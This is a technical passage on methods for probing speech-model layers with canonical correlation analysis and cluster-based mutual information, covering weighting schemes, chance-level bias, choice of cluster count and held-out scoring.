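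Morcos and colleagues define the weights using the first of the two layers and mention in a footnote that the measure is not symmetric. According to Pasad, however, their original code computes the weights from whichever side has fewer dimensions. For the targets described earlier, that side is always the target, because the longest of them, the one-hot word vector, has 500 coordinates, while a layer in the smaller wav2vec 2.0 has 768. PWCCA therefore favours directions that account for more of the target, and the usual description, that it favours directions that matter to the representation, does not apply.

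With balanced one-hot labels, weights computed from the target vary only moderately. For 39 equally frequent phones, a projection of the target that splits them into two groups of about the same size gets the highest possible weight, and one that separates a single phone from the rest gets about a third of that. The weighted mean therefore tends to stay closer to the plain mean than it would with weights from a representation whose directions have very different variances.

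Another drawback of weights from the representation is that they depend on how a direction is spread over the coordinates. Suppose two uncorrelated directions have the same variance, but one lies in a single coordinate and the other spreads evenly over four. The second direction has four inner products, each half as large as the first direction's single one, so it gets twice the weight. Rotating the coordinates would change these weights without changing any distance between representations. Kornblith and colleagues list PWCCA as a measure that rotations can alter, so Pasad's statement that rotations affect none of the tools in the thesis is too broad.

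Squaring the inner products solves this problem. Kornblith and colleagues show that if the correlations are squared too, the weighted mean becomes the R² of linear regression, the share of the representation's variance that the target can predict. In the example, R² is (100 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.81)/101, or just under 5%. It is this low because the coordinate that the target predicts very well has hardly any variance.

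### One-hot labels and discriminant analysis

With one-hot labels, CCA is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, which finds projections where the class averages are far apart compared with the spread within each class. Ronald Fisher introduced discriminant analysis in 1936, the same year Hotelling introduced CCA, to distinguish iris species by their flower measurements.

To see why the two methods agree, consider what a projection of a one-hot vector is. The vector has a 1 in one position, so the projection simply picks out the weight in b for that class. Choosing b therefore means assigning a number to each class, with no restriction on what the numbers are. For any given projection of the representation, the numbers that correlate best with it are its averages within each class, because these are the best predictions of the projection from the label. The squared correlation then equals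 the share of the projection's variance that lies between the classes:

$$\rho^2=\frac{a^\top S_B\,a}{a^\top S_T\,a},\qquad S_B=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,(m_k-m)(m_k-m)^\top$$

Here K is the number of classes, $p_k$ is the share of examples in class k, $m_k$ is the average representation in that class, and m is the average of all the representations. $S_B$ is the between-class scatter, and $S_T$ is the total scatter, which equals $C_{xx}$. The squared canonical correlations are the eigenvalues of $S_T^{-1}S_B$.

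In the earlier example, the coordinate has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the last two words are labeled "agree". The class averages are 2 and 6, each 2 away from the overall average of 4, so the variance between the classes is 4. The total variance is 5. The ratio of the two is 0.8, and its square root is 0.89, the correlation calculated at the start. Fisher's method instead divides the variance between the classes by the variance within them, which is 1 here, and gets 4. In general, Fisher's ratio is ρ²/(1 − ρ²), which rises whenever ρ² does, so both methods choose the same projections.

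CCA on one-hot labels fits a standard linear classifier but gives correlations instead of accuracy. Statisticians also use the sum of the squared correlations, known as Pillai's trace, to test whether several groups have different averages.

With K classes, at most K − 1 canonical correlations can be above zero, because the differences between the class averages and the overall average sum to zero when weighted by class size and so span at most K − 1 dimensions. The limit is 38 for 39 phones and 499 for 500 words. If a program divides by 39 instead of 38 when it computes the mean correlation, the highest possible score is 38/39, or 0.97. This hardly matters for a layer profile, because it lowers every layer's score by the same factor, but the effect is larger for a property with few classes. With two classes, such a program could never give a mean above 0.5, even if the representation separated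 them perfectly.

The same procedure works for any set of labels. In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) used PWCCA with one-hot vectors for phonemes, words, and speakers. For speakers, they averaged each utterance into one vector and labeled it with the speaker's identity.

### Why the top correlation fails on labels

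Suppose that a layer has a projection with one value for every "sh" and another value for every other phone, and that the other 38 phones have identical average representations. The network has learned to recognise only "sh". The class averages differ in only one dimension, so the first canonical correlation is 1 and the remaining 37 are 0. The layer gets a perfect score on the top correlation even though it cannot distinguish "p" from "s". The mean over the 38 possible directions is 1/38, or about 0.03, which describes the layer much better.

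Pasad uses a similar argument to explain why the top correlation was high in every layer for both phones and words. If b has a 1 for one class and 0 for all the others, the projected target marks the examples of that class. CCA then only has to find a projection of the representation that is higher for these examples than for the rest. Finding the first pair of projections is therefore never harder than separating one class from all the others, so a high top correlation is weak evidence that the representation distinguishes all 39 phones.

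In practice, though, the first pair is more likely to capture a broad division, such as that between vowels and consonants, than a single phone. The reason is that a rare class contributes little variance. If the averages of two groups are δ standard deviations apart, measured by the spread within the groups, and one group makes up a share p of the examples, the correlation satisfies

$$\rho^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{1+p(1-p)\,\delta^2}$$

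With a gap of 5 standard deviations, a threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify fewer than 1% of the examples, assuming normal distributions. This gap gives a correlation of 0.93 between two groups of equal size, but only 0.62 between a single phone and the other 38. The top correlation can therefore be high even when the network has learned very little about individual phones, since a division into two large groups is often easy to hear in the raw sound.

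The formula also shows that a canonical correlation does not translate directly into accuracy. Here, a simple threshold could identify the phone almost without error, even though the correlation is only 0.62. The mean correlation over many classes can therefore be low even when classification is good, particularly if each class is a small share of the sample.

### Why scores for embeddings and labels differ in height

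The argument about class averages also applies to most of the embeddings in Pasad's thesis. The pronunciation, part-of-speech and sense vectors are the same for every recording of a word, so a projection of one of these vectors assigns a number to each word. These numbers can no longer be chosen freely, because each must be a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, and words with similar embeddings must get similar numbers. With 41-coordinate sense vectors for 4,000 words, for example, 41 weights determine all 4,000 numbers.

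With one-hot vectors, CCA can use any assignment of numbers to words, including every assignment that the embedding allows. Without regularisation, each canonical correlation with the embedding is therefore no higher than the corresponding one with one-hot vectors for the same recordings. Differences between recordings of the same word, such as the speaker's voice, also limit both scores, because the target does not vary with them.

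The mean correlation can easily be higher for the embedding than for one-hot labels because it averages fewer correlations. It covers at most 41 for sense vectors and up to 500 for one-hot words, most of them from later projections, where high correlations are harder to reach. A layer with a mean of 0.6 for sense vectors and 0.4 for one-hot words therefore does not necessarily encode word meaning better than word identity. Comparing layers on the same target is safer than comparing targets within a layer.

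### Which summary to use

Pasad tested ten ways of summarising the correlations. Three were the mean, the top correlation and PWCCA, and four were SVCCA with thresholds of 0.99, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The other three averaged only the highest correlations, using just enough of them to reach 90%, 70% or 50% of the total. Pasad compared these summaries on the smaller and larger versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec (another speech model trained without transcripts), with phones, words and sense vectors as targets.

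All the variants except the top correlation gave similar layer profiles. For sense vectors, even the top correlation gave a similar profile, so its failure seems to be specific to one-hot labels. Pasad recommends PWCCA or the plain mean because neither requires choosing a threshold or a number of directions. Both are also quick to compute. One run of PWCCA on a layer of the smaller wav2vec 2.0 took 1.4 seconds for phones and 4.3 seconds for words on an ordinary processor.

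The two-coordinate example might lead us to expect less agreement, because it was built so that the direction with the most variance had the lowest correlation. In these speech models, the variants evidently do not conflict in that way from layer to layer. However, they agree only on the shape of the curves, and their scores can still differ a great deal. A PWCCA score of 0.6 in one study and a mean correlation of 0.5 in another therefore do not show which network encodes more.

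For labels, the plain mean is probably the better default. It is easy to explain, doesn't change when the two sides are swapped, and weights every distinction among the classes equally. PWCCA makes sense for comparing results with existing speech studies, most of which use it, or for emphasising directions with high variance. A report that uses PWCCA should state which side supplied the weights. Any report should also give the constants on the diagonals and, for SVCCA, the exact definition of the threshold.

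## Computing mutual information between clustered representations and labels

Once the representations are clustered, discrete MI is easy to compute from a table of counts for each cluster-label pair. The clustering needs more care because it determines how much of the information in the vectors the table retains.

### From vectors to a score

The usual clustering method is k-means, which divides a set of vectors into k groups, each with a centre. It starts with k initial centres and assigns every vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving. Each round lowers the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres. Pasad used a faster variant, mini-batch k-means, which updates the centres using one random batch of 1,500 phones or 4,000 words at a time.

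K-means only makes local improvements, so a poor start can leave it with poor clusters. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) used 20 random starts in *HuBERT*, the paper that introduced the HuBERT speech model. They also repeated the clustering ten times for each of several settings, and the normalised MI between clusters and phones had a standard deviation of at most 0.012, so chance in the clustering had little effect, at least for phones.

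Next, the researcher assigns every vector in the evaluation sample to its nearest centre. Pasad and colleagues fitted the centres on the training portion of LibriSpeech and assigned about 7,600 phones and 6,900 words from the development portion. The rest of the calculation uses only each example's cluster number and label.

Counting these pairs gives a table with one row per cluster and one column per label. The table below gives the counts for the 100 spoken words in the earlier example.

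| | "agree" | "degree" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Cluster 2 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Let $n_{cy}$ be the count in a cell, $n_c$ and $n_y$ the totals of its row and column, and N the number of examples. Replacing the probabilities in the definition of mutual information with shares of the sample gives

$$I(C;Y)=\sum_{c,y}\frac{n_{cy}}{N}\,\log\frac{N\,n_{cy}}{n_c\,n_y}$$

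The fraction inside the logarithm is the ratio of the cell's count to $n_c n_y/N$, the count expected if cluster and label were unrelated. In this table, the expected count is 25 in every cell. A cell with 40 words contributes 0.4 × ln(40/25), or 0.188, and a cell with 10 words contributes 0.1 × ln(10/25), or −0.092. The four contributions add up to 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.28 bits. A single cell's contribution can be negative, but the total cannot. Empty cells contribute zero.

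The last step is to divide the MI by the entropy of the labels, computed from the column totals. For two equally frequent words, this entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the normalised MI is 0.28. Pasad and colleagues did not normalise their 2021 scores, which had a maximum of 3.6 nats for phones and 6.2 for words. A score of 3.1 nats would therefore be 86% of the maximum for phones but only 50% for words. Pasad's thesis reports normalised scores.

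Normalisation can differ between software packages. By default, the normalised mutual information function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, divides by the average of the label entropy and the cluster entropy. This gives lower scores when the clusters far outnumber the labels.

### What clustering loses

With unlimited data, clustering can lose information about the label but cannot add any. A vector determines its cluster, so someone who knows the vector learns nothing new from the cluster number. The information in the vector therefore splits into two parts:

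$$I(X;Y)=I(C;Y)+I(X;Y\mid C)$$

The last term is the information about the label that the vector carries beyond its cluster number. It cannot be negative, so I(C;Y) is at most I(X;Y). This is a case of the data-processing inequality, under which no function of X can carry more information about Y than X does.

Merging clusters has the same effect. Merging the two clusters in the table would give a single cluster with 50 words of each kind and a score of 0. Splitting a cluster can recover information. If the first cluster splits into one with 30 "agree" and 2 "degree" and another with 10 "agree" and 8 "degree", the score rises from 0.28 to 0.35 bits. If it splits into two clusters with 20 "agree" and 5 "degree" each, the score does not change, because the proportions are the same as before. In a small sample, however, even an arbitrary split usually makes the proportions differ a little between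 the new clusters, which biases the estimate upward.

How much information clustering loses depends on how strongly the property affects the distances between vectors. In the example of the four spoken words at (2, −4), (−4, 2), (4, −2) and (−2, 4), the last two are both "agree", and CCA could pick them out from the sum of the coordinates. K-means with two clusters groups the first word with the third and the second with the fourth, because those pairs are closest together. Each cluster contains one "agree" and one other word, so the discrete MI is 0. Four clusters would give a perfect score, but only because each word would have its own cluster.

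Something similar may explain why Pasad's measures disagree about phones in the smaller data2vec. Across layers, CCA gave a curve with two peaks, and a linear classifier gave a similar curve. Discrete MI peaked at layer 4 and then fell steadily, as did two other measures that depend on distances between vectors. The later layers may still distinguish phones, but in directions that contribute little to distance. Pasad suspects that clustering distorts the curves. A fall in discrete MI between layers is therefore weak evidence that the information has been lost.

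A cluster number also leaves out how close a vector is to the other centres. In *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that speech models encoded phones slightly better when trained to predict the full cluster probabilities than when all but the largest probability were shuffled among the clusters.

### A relation that CCA misses

Suppose a representation has two coordinates, and the examples form four tight groups of equal size around (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). An example has label A if the product of its coordinates is positive, as in the first two groups, and label B if it is negative, as in the last two.

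Both classes have the same average, (0, 0). CCA on one-hot labels depends entirely on differences between the class averages, so the canonical correlation is 0, even though the vector determines the label.

With four clusters, k-means can place one centre in each group. Every cluster then contains a single label, and the discrete MI is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally frequent labels. With two clusters, the total squared distance is smallest when each cluster combines two neighbouring groups, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Neighbouring groups always have different labels, so both clusters are half A and half B, and the MI is about 0. With three clusters, two neighbouring groups share a cluster and the other two have one each, so the MI is 0.5 bits.

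Even with four clusters, two centres may start in the same group and stay there, leaving one centre to cover two neighbouring groups. The score is then 0.5 bits again, which is one reason to run the clustering from several starts and keep the result with the smallest total distance from points to their centres.

The example is artificial, and real representations may contain little of this kind of structure. Pasad found that discrete MI and CCA gave similar layer profiles for words in the smaller wav2vec 2.0, so there is no sign in that model of a large nonlinear component that only clustering detects.

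### Choosing the number of clusters

A small k limits the score because a cluster number cannot carry more information than its own entropy, which is at most log k. For example, two clusters can provide at most 1 of the about 9 bits needed to identify one of 500 equally frequent words.

Having as many clusters as classes removes this limit, but a perfect score then requires each class to form exactly one cluster. A phone may well form several, for instance because men and women pronounce it at different pitches or because the neighbouring sounds differ. Hsu and colleagues point out that what the clusters represent depends on k, ranging from broad classes such as vowels and consonants when k is small to parts of single phones when k is large.

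Several studies have used about ten clusters per class. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* used 10,000 clusters for 1,000 words and word pieces, and Pasad and colleagues used 500 for 39 phones and 5,000 for 500 words. To test how much the choice matters, they also tried six values from 39 to 1,000 for phones and six from 500 to 5,000 for words. The layer profiles hardly changed, but the scores moved towards 1 as the number of clusters grew, which made the differences between layers harder to see.

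Mutual information can be high because k is close to the number of evaluation examples, since a cluster that contains a single word determines that word's label, whatever the network has learned. Pasad and colleagues used 6,900 evaluation words, or only 1.4 per cluster when k is 5,000. The text study had 5 million occurrences, or 500 per cluster. The stable profiles in Pasad's tests support comparisons between layers, but a high normalised MI for words at k = 5,000 is weak evidence on its own that the network encodes word identity.

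The running time is also proportional to k, the number of clusters. On an ordinary processor, Pasad measured 6.6 seconds for one layer of the smaller wav2vec 2.0 when using 39 clusters for phones, and 129 seconds when using 500 clusters for words. At that rate, 5,000 clusters would take more than 20 minutes per layer, compared with 4.3 seconds for PWCCA.

The amount of data used to fit the centres seems less important. When Hsu and colleagues increased it from 1 hour of speech to 100, the normalised MI rose by at most 0.012. One hour contains about 180,000 frames, or 360 for each of 500 centres. Pasad's 427,000 training words provide only 85 for each of 5,000 centres, so this result may not fully apply to words.

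A researcher should use the same k for every layer and model in a comparison and repeat the analysis with at least one other value of k. It also makes sense to choose a k that leaves dozens of evaluation examples per cluster. For 7,600 phones, that favours about 150 clusters over 500.

### Phone purity, cluster purity and phone-normalised MI

HuBERT learns by predicting cluster numbers, so its developers wanted to know how well the clusters matched phones. Hsu and colleagues labelled every frame with its phone by forced alignment and calculated three measures from the table of counts. Two of them are purities:

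$$\text{phone purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\max_y n_{cy},\qquad \text{cluster purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_y\max_c n_{cy}$$

Phone purity is the share of frames whose phone is the most common one in their cluster. It equals the frame-level accuracy of a transcription that replaces each cluster number with that cluster's most common phone. Cluster purity is the share of frames that fall in the most common cluster for their phone, so it is high when most frames of each phone are in one cluster. The third measure, phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI), is the normalised MI described above, computed over frames with phones as the labels.

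The "agree" and "degree" example, which uses words instead of phones, shows how the measures differ. The second column gives the scores after splitting the first cluster into two groups, one with counts of 30 and 2 and the other with counts of 10 and 8.

| Measure | Two clusters | Three clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Phone purity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cluster purity | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Normalised MI | 0.28 | 0.35 |

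Phone purity does not change, because "agree" is the most common word in both of the new clusters. Normalised MI rises because one of them is 94% "agree", which makes the word much more certain for the 32 examples in it. Cluster purity falls because "agree" is now spread over more clusters.

All three measures also depend on k in practice. Hsu and colleagues clustered MFCCs, a standard summary of the sound spectrum, using 39 numbers per frame. Going from 100 to 500 clusters raised phone purity from 0.335 to 0.356 and PNMI from 0.255 to 0.287, while cluster purity fell from 0.099 to 0.031. They warn that phone purity is less meaningful for comparing clusterings of different sizes, since it reaches 100% when every frame has its own cluster. The same warning applies to PNMI. The gap between two representations can also change with k. In another experiment, layer 6 of an early version of HuBERT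 had a PNMI 0.32 higher than MFCCs with 100 clusters and 0.40 higher with 500.

Clusters with a higher PNMI are not always more useful for training. When Hsu and colleagues trained HuBERT to predict MFCC clusters, 500 clusters had a higher PNMI than 100 (0.276 against 0.243), but the model trained on 500 clusters had a slightly higher word error rate in speech recognition (18.4% against 17.9%).

Purity is older than HuBERT. *Exploiting Cross-Lingual Knowledge in Unsupervised Acoustic Modeling for Low-Resource Languages* (2020), a thesis on languages with little transcribed speech, already describes it as a common measure. It also notes that counting silence as a phone biases purity, presumably upward, because silence is frequent and easy to detect. Researchers interested in speech sounds can leave out the silent frames.

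The rule for assigning frames to clusters also affects how well the clusters match phones. Ordinary k-means assigns each frame separately. *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation* (2024) kept the k-means centres but required whole segments of neighbouring frames to share a cluster, which improved both purities in every configuration. Part of the mismatch between clusters and phones therefore comes from assigning frames separately rather than from the representation.

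### The link with canonical correlations for Gaussian data

Canonical correlations determine mutual information exactly if the representation and the target are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of their coordinates has a normal distribution. The formula is

$$I(X;Y)=-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\ln\left(1-\rho_i^2\right)$$

CCA pairs up projections so that each is uncorrelated with all the others except its partner. For jointly Gaussian variables, uncorrelated means independent, so the mutual information is a sum over the pairs, as *On the Distribution of the Information Density of Gaussian Random Vectors* (2021) explains. If the two projections in a pair have correlation ρ, knowing one multiplies the variance of the other by 1 − ρ². The entropy of a normal distribution with variance σ² is ½ ln(2πeσ²), so the pair contributes −½ ln(1 − ρ²) to the sum.

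For the canonical correlations of 0.9 and 0.2 in the earlier example, the two terms are −½ ln 0.19, or 0.83, and −½ ln 0.96, or 0.02. If the data are Gaussian, the mutual information is their sum, 0.85 nats. The first pair contributes 98% of this total but only 82% of the sum of the correlations.

The formula can also summarise canonical correlations, and *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) proposes a metric motivated by it. But its terms grow without limit as a correlation approaches 1. A correlation of 0.99 contributes 1.96 nats and one of 0.999 contributes 3.11, so a tiny error in estimating a high correlation can outweigh all the other terms.

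For weak correlations, each term is close to ρ²/2, so the mutual information is about half the sum of the squared correlations. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) reports that the full sum approximates Wyner's common information in this case. Wyner's common information is the least information that a third variable must carry about two others to make them independent given that variable.

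The formula does not apply to phone or word labels, because one-hot vectors are not Gaussian. Its result can be too high or too low. In an earlier example, two groups of equal size, 5 standard deviations apart, had a canonical correlation of 0.93. The formula gives about 1 nat, which is more than the label's entropy of 0.69 nats. If the groups were separated perfectly, it would give infinity. For the four groups at (±1, ±1), it gives 0, although the true mutual information is 1 bit.

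Embeddings are continuous but not necessarily Gaussian, and collecting more data may not remove the error. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper that uses the formula, includes a case where the correlation is zero while the mutual information grows without limit.

*Max-Sliced Mutual Information* (Tsur, Goldfeld and Greenewald, 2023) keeps the linear projections of CCA but chooses them to maximise mutual information instead of correlation. For Gaussian data, the best projections are the same as in CCA. For the four groups, the sum of the two coordinates is near 2 or −2 for label A and near 0 for label B, so this single projection carries the full bit of information that CCA misses. However, the method estimates mutual information by training a neural network, and the main convenience of CCA and discrete MI is that they don't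 require this.

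## Chance levels, sample size and held-out scoring

CCA and discrete MI both give scores above zero even when the representation and the target are unrelated. In a finite sample, some projection of 768 coordinates will correlate with any target by chance, and some clusters will happen to contain more "agree" than "degree". The size of this effect depends on the number of examples and the number of coordinates or clusters, and at sample sizes common in speech research it can make up a large part of the score. Unless a source is named, the chance levels below were calculated from published sample sizes and do not appear in the studies themselves.

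### Canonical correlations between unrelated data

With two spoken words and a single coordinate, the correlation with any label that differs between the words is 1 or −1, because a straight line always passes through two points. Extra coordinates make perfect correlation possible in larger samples. Centring the data makes each coordinate's n values sum to zero, which leaves n − 1 degrees of freedom. If n − 1 of the centred coordinates are linearly independent, their weighted sums can match any centred target, so all the canonical correlations are 1. For 768 coordinates, this happens with 769 examples or fewer.

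With more examples, the chance level falls gradually. It follows from the orthonormal bases $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ introduced earlier, since the squared canonical correlations add up to the sum of the squared entries of $Q_Y^\top Q_X$. Each column of $Q_Y$ has length 1. If the target is unrelated to the representation, the column points in a random direction in a space of n − 1 dimensions, so on average each perpendicular direction in that space gets an equal share, 1/(n − 1), of its squared length. The representation covers $d_x$ of these directions and therefore captures $d_x/(n-1)$ of the column. Adding this up over the $d_y$ columns and dividing by the number of canonical correlations gives

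$$E\left[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\rho_i^2\right]=\frac{d_x\,d_y}{(n-1)\min(d_x,d_y)}=\frac{\max(d_x,d_y)}{n-1}$$

If a representation with 768 coordinates is unrelated to the labels, the expected mean squared canonical correlation over 7,000 examples is 768/6,999, or 0.11, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. The plain mean is lower, about 0.30 for 500 word labels, because the correlations vary. Random matrix theory predicts that they range from about 0.07 to 0.57, so the top correlation alone would suggest a fairly strong relationship even though none exists.

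The chance level also rises with the width of the network. The larger version of wav2vec 2.0 has 1,024 numbers per time step, and its chance correlation for the same 7,000 examples is about 0.38. A researcher who compared the two versions by their correlations could conclude that the larger one encodes slightly more, even if neither encodes anything.

For the mean of the squares there is a simple correction, known to statisticians as the adjusted R². It requires a target with no more dimensions than the representation:

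$$R^2_{\mathrm{adj}}=\frac{R^2-c}{1-c},\qquad c=\frac{d_x}{n-1}$$

With these 768 coordinates and 7,000 examples, the correction lowers a mean square of 0.50 to 0.44. It does not apply to the plain mean or to PWCCA. For those two scores, the researcher can shuffle the targets among the examples, rerun the whole analysis, and report the result next to the real score.

### Scoring the projections on other examples

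Held-out scoring prevents most of the problem. In their 2022 comparison of speech models, Pasad and colleagues divided each sample into ten parts. They fitted the projections on eight, used one to choose the constants on the diagonals, and computed the score on the last. They did this for three divisions of each of three samples, so each published score is an average of nine. Pasad's thesis uses the same procedure.

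With 7,000 words, the researcher fits the projections on 5,600 and scores them on another 700. If the representation and target are unrelated, a pair of projections that correlates on the first group has an expected correlation of 0 on the second, with a typical error of about 0.04 for a single pair. This holds only if the researcher applies the fitted projections to the test words without refitting them. Running CCA again on the 700 test words would make every correlation 1 or very close to it, because there are more coordinates (768) than words.

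Held-out scores are biased downward, because projections fitted on 5,600 words partly fit the noise in those words and so do worse on new words than the best projections would. The value for unlimited data therefore usually lies between the score on the fitting data and the held-out score. The test set also has few examples of rare classes. With 14 recordings per word, a random tenth of the sample contains no recordings of nearly a quarter of the words, which is a good reason to average scores over several splits.

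Neighbouring frames are so similar that splitting them at random would put near-copies of the same moment in both the fitting and held-out sets. Keeping each utterance within one set is safer, and keeping each speaker within one set is safer still.

Pasad reports that the layer profiles from PWCCA were the same with and without the split, and suggests that the extra computation may be unnecessary. Pasad adds in a footnote that this applies to the profiles and not necessarily to the absolute values. Pasad and colleagues had also noted in 2022 that their 2021 study in effect scored the projections on the data used to fit them, and that the profiles looked similar either way.

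This is what we would expect from the formula for the chance level. If the true mean square for a layer is R², the expected score on the fitting data is roughly c + (1 − c)R². All transformer layers of one model have the same number of coordinates, so they share the same c and their order does not change. Their scores do rise, however, and the order of models with different widths can change. Skipping the held-out split is therefore reasonable for finding the best layer of one model, but a mistake when claiming that a layer has a correlation of, say, 0.5 with word meaning.

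### When every recording of a word has the same target

A random split of the recordings can inflate the held-out CCA score for pronunciation, part-of-speech or sense vectors. Every recording of "family" has the same sense vector, and a random split puts some of these recordings in the fitting data and others in the test data. If the network encodes word identity, CCA can match "family" to its vector in the fitting data and reuse that match in the test data. This would raise the score to some extent even if the vectors were random numbers.

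The effective sample size lies between the number of recordings and the number of different words. Pasad's sample for sense vectors has 167,000 recordings of 4,000 words. The chance correlation on the fitting data would be about 0.07 if the recordings were unrelated, and about 0.44 if the representation were identical in every recording of a word, since there would then be only 4,000 distinct pairs.

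The 2021 study had a much smaller sample for its word embeddings, about 4,800 recordings of 2,700 words. By the same calculation, its chance level was between 0.40 and 0.53 for the smaller wav2vec 2.0 and between 0.46 and 0.62 for the larger version. The layer profiles may still be right, but the heights of the GloVe curves are weak evidence of how much word meaning the network encodes.

The solution is to split the data by word type, keeping all recordings of a word in the same part. For the sense vectors, a researcher could fit the projections on 3,200 words, choose the constants on 400 others, and compute the score on the remaining 400. The score can then be high only if words with similar meanings have similar representations. Related forms such as "family" and "families" should also go in the same part, because they sound alike and have similar vectors. Sound can also help predict grammar,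 so the untrained-network baseline is still needed.

Another option is to shuffle the vectors among words instead of recordings, so that every recording of "family" gets the vector of "hamper". This preserves everything except the link between words and their meanings. If the shuffled vectors score nearly as high as the real ones under a random split, most of the score comes from word identity.

Neither option makes sense for one-hot words, because CCA has no examples from which to learn a weight for the coordinate of a word that is missing from the fitting data. The right test here is a split by recording, preferably with different speakers on each side.

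### The upward bias of counted mutual information

The chance level of discrete MI comes from errors in estimating entropy. Counting tends to underestimate entropy, because a small sample misses many of the rarer values and makes the rest look more predictable than they are. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, reviews the standard approximation for a variable with m possible values and N examples:

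$$\mathrm{bias}(\hat H)\approx-\frac{m-1}{2N}$$

Mutual information equals H(C) + H(Y) − H(C,Y), where C is the cluster and Y the label. With k clusters and K labels, the joint distribution has up to kK values, far more than either variable alone. Its entropy therefore has the largest error, and because it enters with a minus sign, the score is too high:

$$\mathrm{bias}(\hat I)\approx\frac{(kK-1)-(k-1)-(K-1)}{2N}=\frac{(k-1)(K-1)}{2N}$$

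The CCA formula gives the same result. One-hot vectors for clusters and labels have k − 1 and K − 1 free dimensions, so when clusters and labels are unrelated, the squared canonical correlations add up to (k − 1)(K − 1)/(N − 1) on average. Each weak correlation adds about half its square to the mutual information, so the mutual information averages about (k − 1)(K − 1)/(2(N − 1)).

For the table of 100 spoken words, with two clusters and two labels, the bias is 0.005 nats, which hardly affects a score of 0.19. But Pasad and colleagues used 500 clusters, 39 phones and about 7,600 examples. For these values the formula gives a bias of 1.2 nats, a third of the maximum of 3.6, so shuffled phone labels would have a normalised MI of about 0.3.

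The formula doesn't work for words. With 5,000 clusters, 500 words and 6,900 examples, it gives 181 nats, although the score can't exceed 6.2. The formula is an approximation for well-filled tables, and this table has 2.5 million cells, or 362 for every example.

A direct count is easy, however. Suppose that the labels are shuffled and that each example is equally likely to fall in any cluster. Almost every example is then the only one in its cell, so the joint entropy of the sample is about ln 6,900, or 8.8 nats. The clusters have an entropy of about 8.1 nats and the labels 6.2. The estimated mutual information is

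$$8.1+6.2-8.8=5.5\ \text{nats}$$

That is 88% of the maximum, even though the labels have no connection with the vectors. The score is this high because about a quarter of the examples are alone in their cluster and another third share theirs with only one other example. If the examples were spread as evenly as possible, 3,100 clusters would contain one example and 1,900 would contain two, and the score would rise to 5.8 nats.

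The table gives the chance level for several designs, assuming equally frequent labels and random filling. The last two rows use the 427,000 training words that Pasad and colleagues used to fit their centres.

| Labels | Clusters | Examples | First-order formula (nats) | Direct calculation (nats) | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 phones | 39 | 7,600 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 39 phones | 150 | 7,600 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 12% |
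| 39 phones | 500 | 7,600 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 39 phones | 1,000 | 7,600 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 46% |
| 500 words | 500 | 6,900 | 18 | 3.6 | 57% |
| 500 words | 5,000 | 6,900 | 181 | 5.5 | 88% |
| 500 words | 500 | 427,000 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 5% |
| 500 words | 5,000 | 427,000 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 30% |

Chance therefore accounts for much of the rise that Pasad observed when increasing the number of clusters. Even with 5 million occurrences, the study of text representations, which used 10,000 clusters and 1,000 words and word pieces, would have a bias of about 1 nat. Frame-level scores for phones are less biased because a single hour of speech contains about 180,000 frames. With 500 clusters, the bias would be about 0.05 nats if the frames were independent, but they are not, so it would be somewhat higher.

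### Why separate data for the centres don't help

Fitting the cluster centres on separate data, as Pasad and colleagues did, does not lower the chance level of discrete MI. The researcher still counts how often each label occurs in each cluster from the same examples that determine the score, and this inflates the score. In CCA, the inflation comes from fitting the projection weights, which the researcher can apply unchanged to held-out data.

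The k-means centres don't cause this bias, because k-means never uses the labels. Even if the labels are shuffled, a cluster with a single example appears to determine that example's label, wherever its centre came from. The bias also appears in Paninski's analysis, which assumes that the researcher chose the bins without looking at the data.

A real held-out version would carry over the table as well. The 427,000 training words have labels, so a researcher could use them to estimate the probability of each label in each cluster, and then measure how well these probabilities predict the labels of the 6,900 development words:

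$$\hat I_{\text{held-out}}=H(Y)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(-\ln q(y_i\mid c_i)\right)$$

Here q is the probability from the training table, and H(Y) is about 6.2 nats because the words are balanced. The table needs some smoothing, such as a small count added to every cell, because a label with an estimated probability of zero would make the score minus infinity. On average, this score is never higher than the true mutual information between cluster and label, so for unrelated data it is zero or negative. However, errors in the table now lower the score, and the method has become a very simple kind of trained classifier.

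### Shuffled labels and adjusted mutual information

The most direct remedy is to keep the clusters, shuffle the labels many times, and average the resulting scores. This takes little time because the clustering, which is the slow step, isn't repeated. It also uses the actual cluster sizes, which are often very uneven, instead of the random filling assumed in the table.

Adjusted mutual information builds this baseline into the score. *FastAMI* (2023) explains that it uses the expected mutual information under random permutations that leave the number and size of the clusters unchanged. *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* (2014) credits the correction to Vinh and colleagues and gives the formula

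$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I-E[I]}{I_{\max}-E[I]}$$

Adjusted mutual information rescales the score so that the value expected for shuffled labels becomes 0 and the chosen maximum becomes 1. Vinh and colleagues derived an exact formula for the expected value, so researchers don't have to shuffle the labels to estimate it.

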